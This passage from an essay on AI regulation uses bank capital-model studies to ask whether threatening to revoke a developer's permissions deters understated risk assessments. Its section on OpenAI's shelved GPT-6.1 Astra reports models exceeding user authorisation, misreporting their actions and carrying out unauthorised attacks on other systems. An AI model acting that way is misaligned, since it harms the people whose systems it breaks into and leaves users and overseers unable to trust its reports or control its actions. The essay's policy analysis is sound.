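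When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation in the sample, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. The average number of exceptions per quarter was 0.54. This estimate controls for lasting differences between banks and for market shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter. Begley and colleagues estimate that the effect corresponds to understating value-at-risk by about 20%. The effect was stronger at banks with large trading businesses, after falls in a bank's share price, and in the quarter after Lehman Brothers collapsed.

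A bank's models might simply have become worse when it was short of capital. To check this, Begley and colleagues used the boundary between the green and yellow zones. A bank with three exceptions in the past three quarters can expect to stay green if it has one more, so it has a strong reason to be careful. A bank with four can expect to turn yellow anyway, so it has less to lose from understating its risk. Near the boundary, banks expecting to stay green averaged 0.50 exceptions in the next quarter, while those expecting to turn yellow averaged 2.48.

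This is the most direct evidence that penalties affect how banks report risk, but the sample contains only 24 observations of banks expecting to be in the yellow zone. The comparison therefore has to include banks with up to seven earlier exceptions, and some of those may just have had bad models. It also provides no evidence about revocation, because Begley and colleagues did not test the boundary with the red zone. They had too few cases, and the incentives there conflict. The multiplier stops rising in the red zone, which encourages banks to understate risk, but banks may also fear losing permission to use their models.

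The evidence on loans is stronger, because several banks often assess the same borrower. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, studied 15 banks' estimates for large shared loans from 2010 to 2013. Banks with less capital reported lower chances of default, by as much as one percentage point, when the median estimate was 0.7%. The pattern remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, so it was not just a result of consistently bolder banks holding less capital and reporting less risk. The estimates from banks with little capital also matched loan prices less closely. The published version, Plosser and Santos (2018), *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, concludes that these results show the perils of regulation that relies on self-reporting.

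*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied the gradual introduction of internal models in Germany. For several years, a bank's estimates determined its capital for some loan portfolios but not for others still awaiting approval. Banks' estimates of the chance that a given firm would default in a given year were 22–29% lower in portfolios where the estimates determined capital. If banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the modelled loans, an increase of 76%.

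The banks charged higher interest on the modelled loans even though they reported lower risk for them, so some people at the banks seem to have known that the reported risk was too low. An AI regulator could look for the same kind of mismatch. For example, if a developer reports that a model is very unlikely to escape its control but forbids its own engineers to connect the model to the internet, the regulator should ask why.

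### How both patterns can be true

Some of the difference comes from timing. Banks in Begley and colleagues' sample averaged 0.09 exceptions a quarter in 2002–06, far below the expected 0.63, then 1.52 in 2007–09 and 0.15 afterwards. A bank can therefore look cautious over many years and still understate its risk during a crisis.

Much of that swing can be explained without assuming that the banks acted strategically. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) found that before the crisis, value-at-risk estimates at five large American banks were roughly twice as high as they should have been, but during the crisis they were too low. The banks' models used about three years of past prices on average, so they adjusted slowly when markets changed. The trading results also included fees, which hid some losses and reduced the number of exceptions.

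Banks with less capital had more exceptions than other banks in the same quarter, which slow models can't easily explain and which looks more like strategy. Overstating risk also costs a bank less in good times. Even in 2008, capital for trading risk averaged only 4.1% of the main regulatory capital of the banks that Begley and colleagues studied, so a healthy bank could afford to overstate its risk and avoid the supervisor's attention. The same capital was much more valuable to a bank that was struggling to raise money.

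Errors also appear faster in trading than in lending. A bad trading model can produce exceptions within weeks, and the bank knows the penalty in advance. Errors in a loan model may take years to appear, and Plosser and Santos note that banks faced no specified penalty for them. This difference fits the deterrence condition, but loans also tie up far more capital, so banks had more to gain from understating their risk. AI assessments resemble loan models in both respects, because errors about catastrophes may stay hidden for years and launching early can be worth a lot.

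### Why a developer might ignore the threat

A developer may not expect the regulator to revoke its reliance on the developer's assessments. If hospitals, banks and government departments depend on the developer's models, officials may decide that even a justified revocation would do too much damage. Formal revocations are rare in banking, so that precedent would do little to convince the developer otherwise. The regulator can make the threat more believable by choosing a fallback that lets ordinary customers keep using the models.

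Errors may also appear after the people responsible have left. An executive who expects to move on in two years gains from an early launch even if the company loses its permission in five. Linking part of executives' pay to later reviews of their assessments would help, though it might also give them a reason to resist those reviews.

Some optimism isn't deliberate. Behn and colleagues found that German banks did not lower their risk estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to internal models. The errors were worst for new loans. This suggests that the models themselves became less reliable once capital depended on them, perhaps because bank staff had less reason to record unfavourable impressions of a borrower. An AI team under pressure to launch might similarly accept a reassuring test result but rerun an alarming one. Threatening to revoke reliance won't correct a belief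 the team sincerely holds, although it may persuade the company to pay a second team to look for mistakes.

Competitive pressure can outweigh the other factors that determine whether the threat of revocation deters a developer. A bank gains most from understating risk when capital is hardest to raise, and it may be able to bear the penalty later, when capital is easier to raise. Similarly, if a developer that is falling behind expects to lose its customers within a year unless it launches now, a permission that would save it money over the next five years is worth little to it. The threat is therefore likely to be weakest for the developers under the most pressure to understate risk, and the regulator should inspect them more often.

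### Caution, concealment and developers that stay away

A strong threat can make assessments too pessimistic. This wastes money, as when a Canadian bank overstated its risk by up to 79%, and makes the assessments less useful. If a developer rates every model as high risk to be safe, the regulator can't tell which ones need attention. The Federal Reserve expected that banks might commit too much capital if the public could see every failure, but thought they would limit the excess to avoid making their trading look riskier than it was.

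Harsher penalties also give developers more reason to hide an error, although lenient treatment of errors they report themselves would offset some of this.

The risk of mistaken revocation may lead honest developers not to apply. Suppose a permission would save a small developer $10 million a year but cost $7 million a year in staff and testing. If the regulator has a 10% chance each year of revoking it by mistake, and each mistake would cost the developer $40 million, that adds an expected cost of $4 million a year. The developer would be $1 million a year better off under the default obligations. This needn't harm the public if those obligations are good, but the regulator would learn less from the developer's own research.

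### When separate permissions weaken the threat

Dividing a permission into parts makes revocation more likely but less costly to the company. Suppose a company-wide permission is worth $400 million, and the regulator would revoke it after only 5% of the failures it detects. The expected loss is $20 million per detected failure. Now suppose the company instead has four domain permissions worth $100 million each, and the regulator would revoke one after 40% of the failures it detects in that domain. The expected loss is then $40 million per detected failure, which gives the company twice as much reason to be careful.

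This advantage can disappear when a false assessment in one domain benefits the whole company. A bank that understates the risk of its currency desk saves capital only on that desk. But if a biological assessment is the only remaining obstacle to a launch worth an extra $60 million to an AI developer, the developer gains the full $60 million by understating that one risk. Even if outsiders were certain to detect the error, the developer would expect to lose only $40 million, which would not deter it.

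The regulator could restore the deterrent by threatening to withdraw every permission if the company deliberately deceived it. If the company faced a 40% chance of losing all four permissions, worth $400 million in total, its expected loss would be $160 million. Revoking them all would still be disruptive, but officials could defend it more easily after proving deception than after finding a faulty test.

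### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer may also be cautious when it has no permission that a regulator could revoke. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, who leads the company's safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on evaluations of whether it stayed within what users had authorised and whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala (2026), *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*).

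The decision had a commercial cost. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, and the news came a day before its annual developer conference. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Investors also seemed to be reacting badly to talk of safety problems, which makes it less likely that the announcement was just a way to attract attention.

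OpenAI thus acted on an unfavourable assessment of its own model without any threat of revocation, but it had other reasons to do so. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, so these faults would have made the product worse as well as more dangerous. OpenAI was also under scrutiny after its agents broke into other organisations' systems. It might have less reason to hold back a model that was pleasant to use but gave dangerous help to a few people planning an attack.

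One decision also can't show how often developers release models after similar results, because the public usually hears about such tests only when a company chooses to discuss them. Knowing that a model did worse than its predecessor doesn't establish how safe either one is. Jackson notes that, on the same day, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, already on the market, had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. He thinks OpenAI probably made the right choice but that no private company should be making it, since its competitors may choose differently.

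A regulator could measure deterrence better by copying the bank studies. It could ask every developer to assess the same downloadable model, as banks assess the same borrower, and check whether the developers with the most to gain from a low risk estimate gave the lowest ones. It could also introduce permissions in one risk domain at a time, in random order, while outsiders assessed the same models in every domain. If developers' estimates fell relative to the outsiders' only in domains where those estimates had begun to determine the developers' duties, the threat of revocation would not be stopping developers from underestimating risk.
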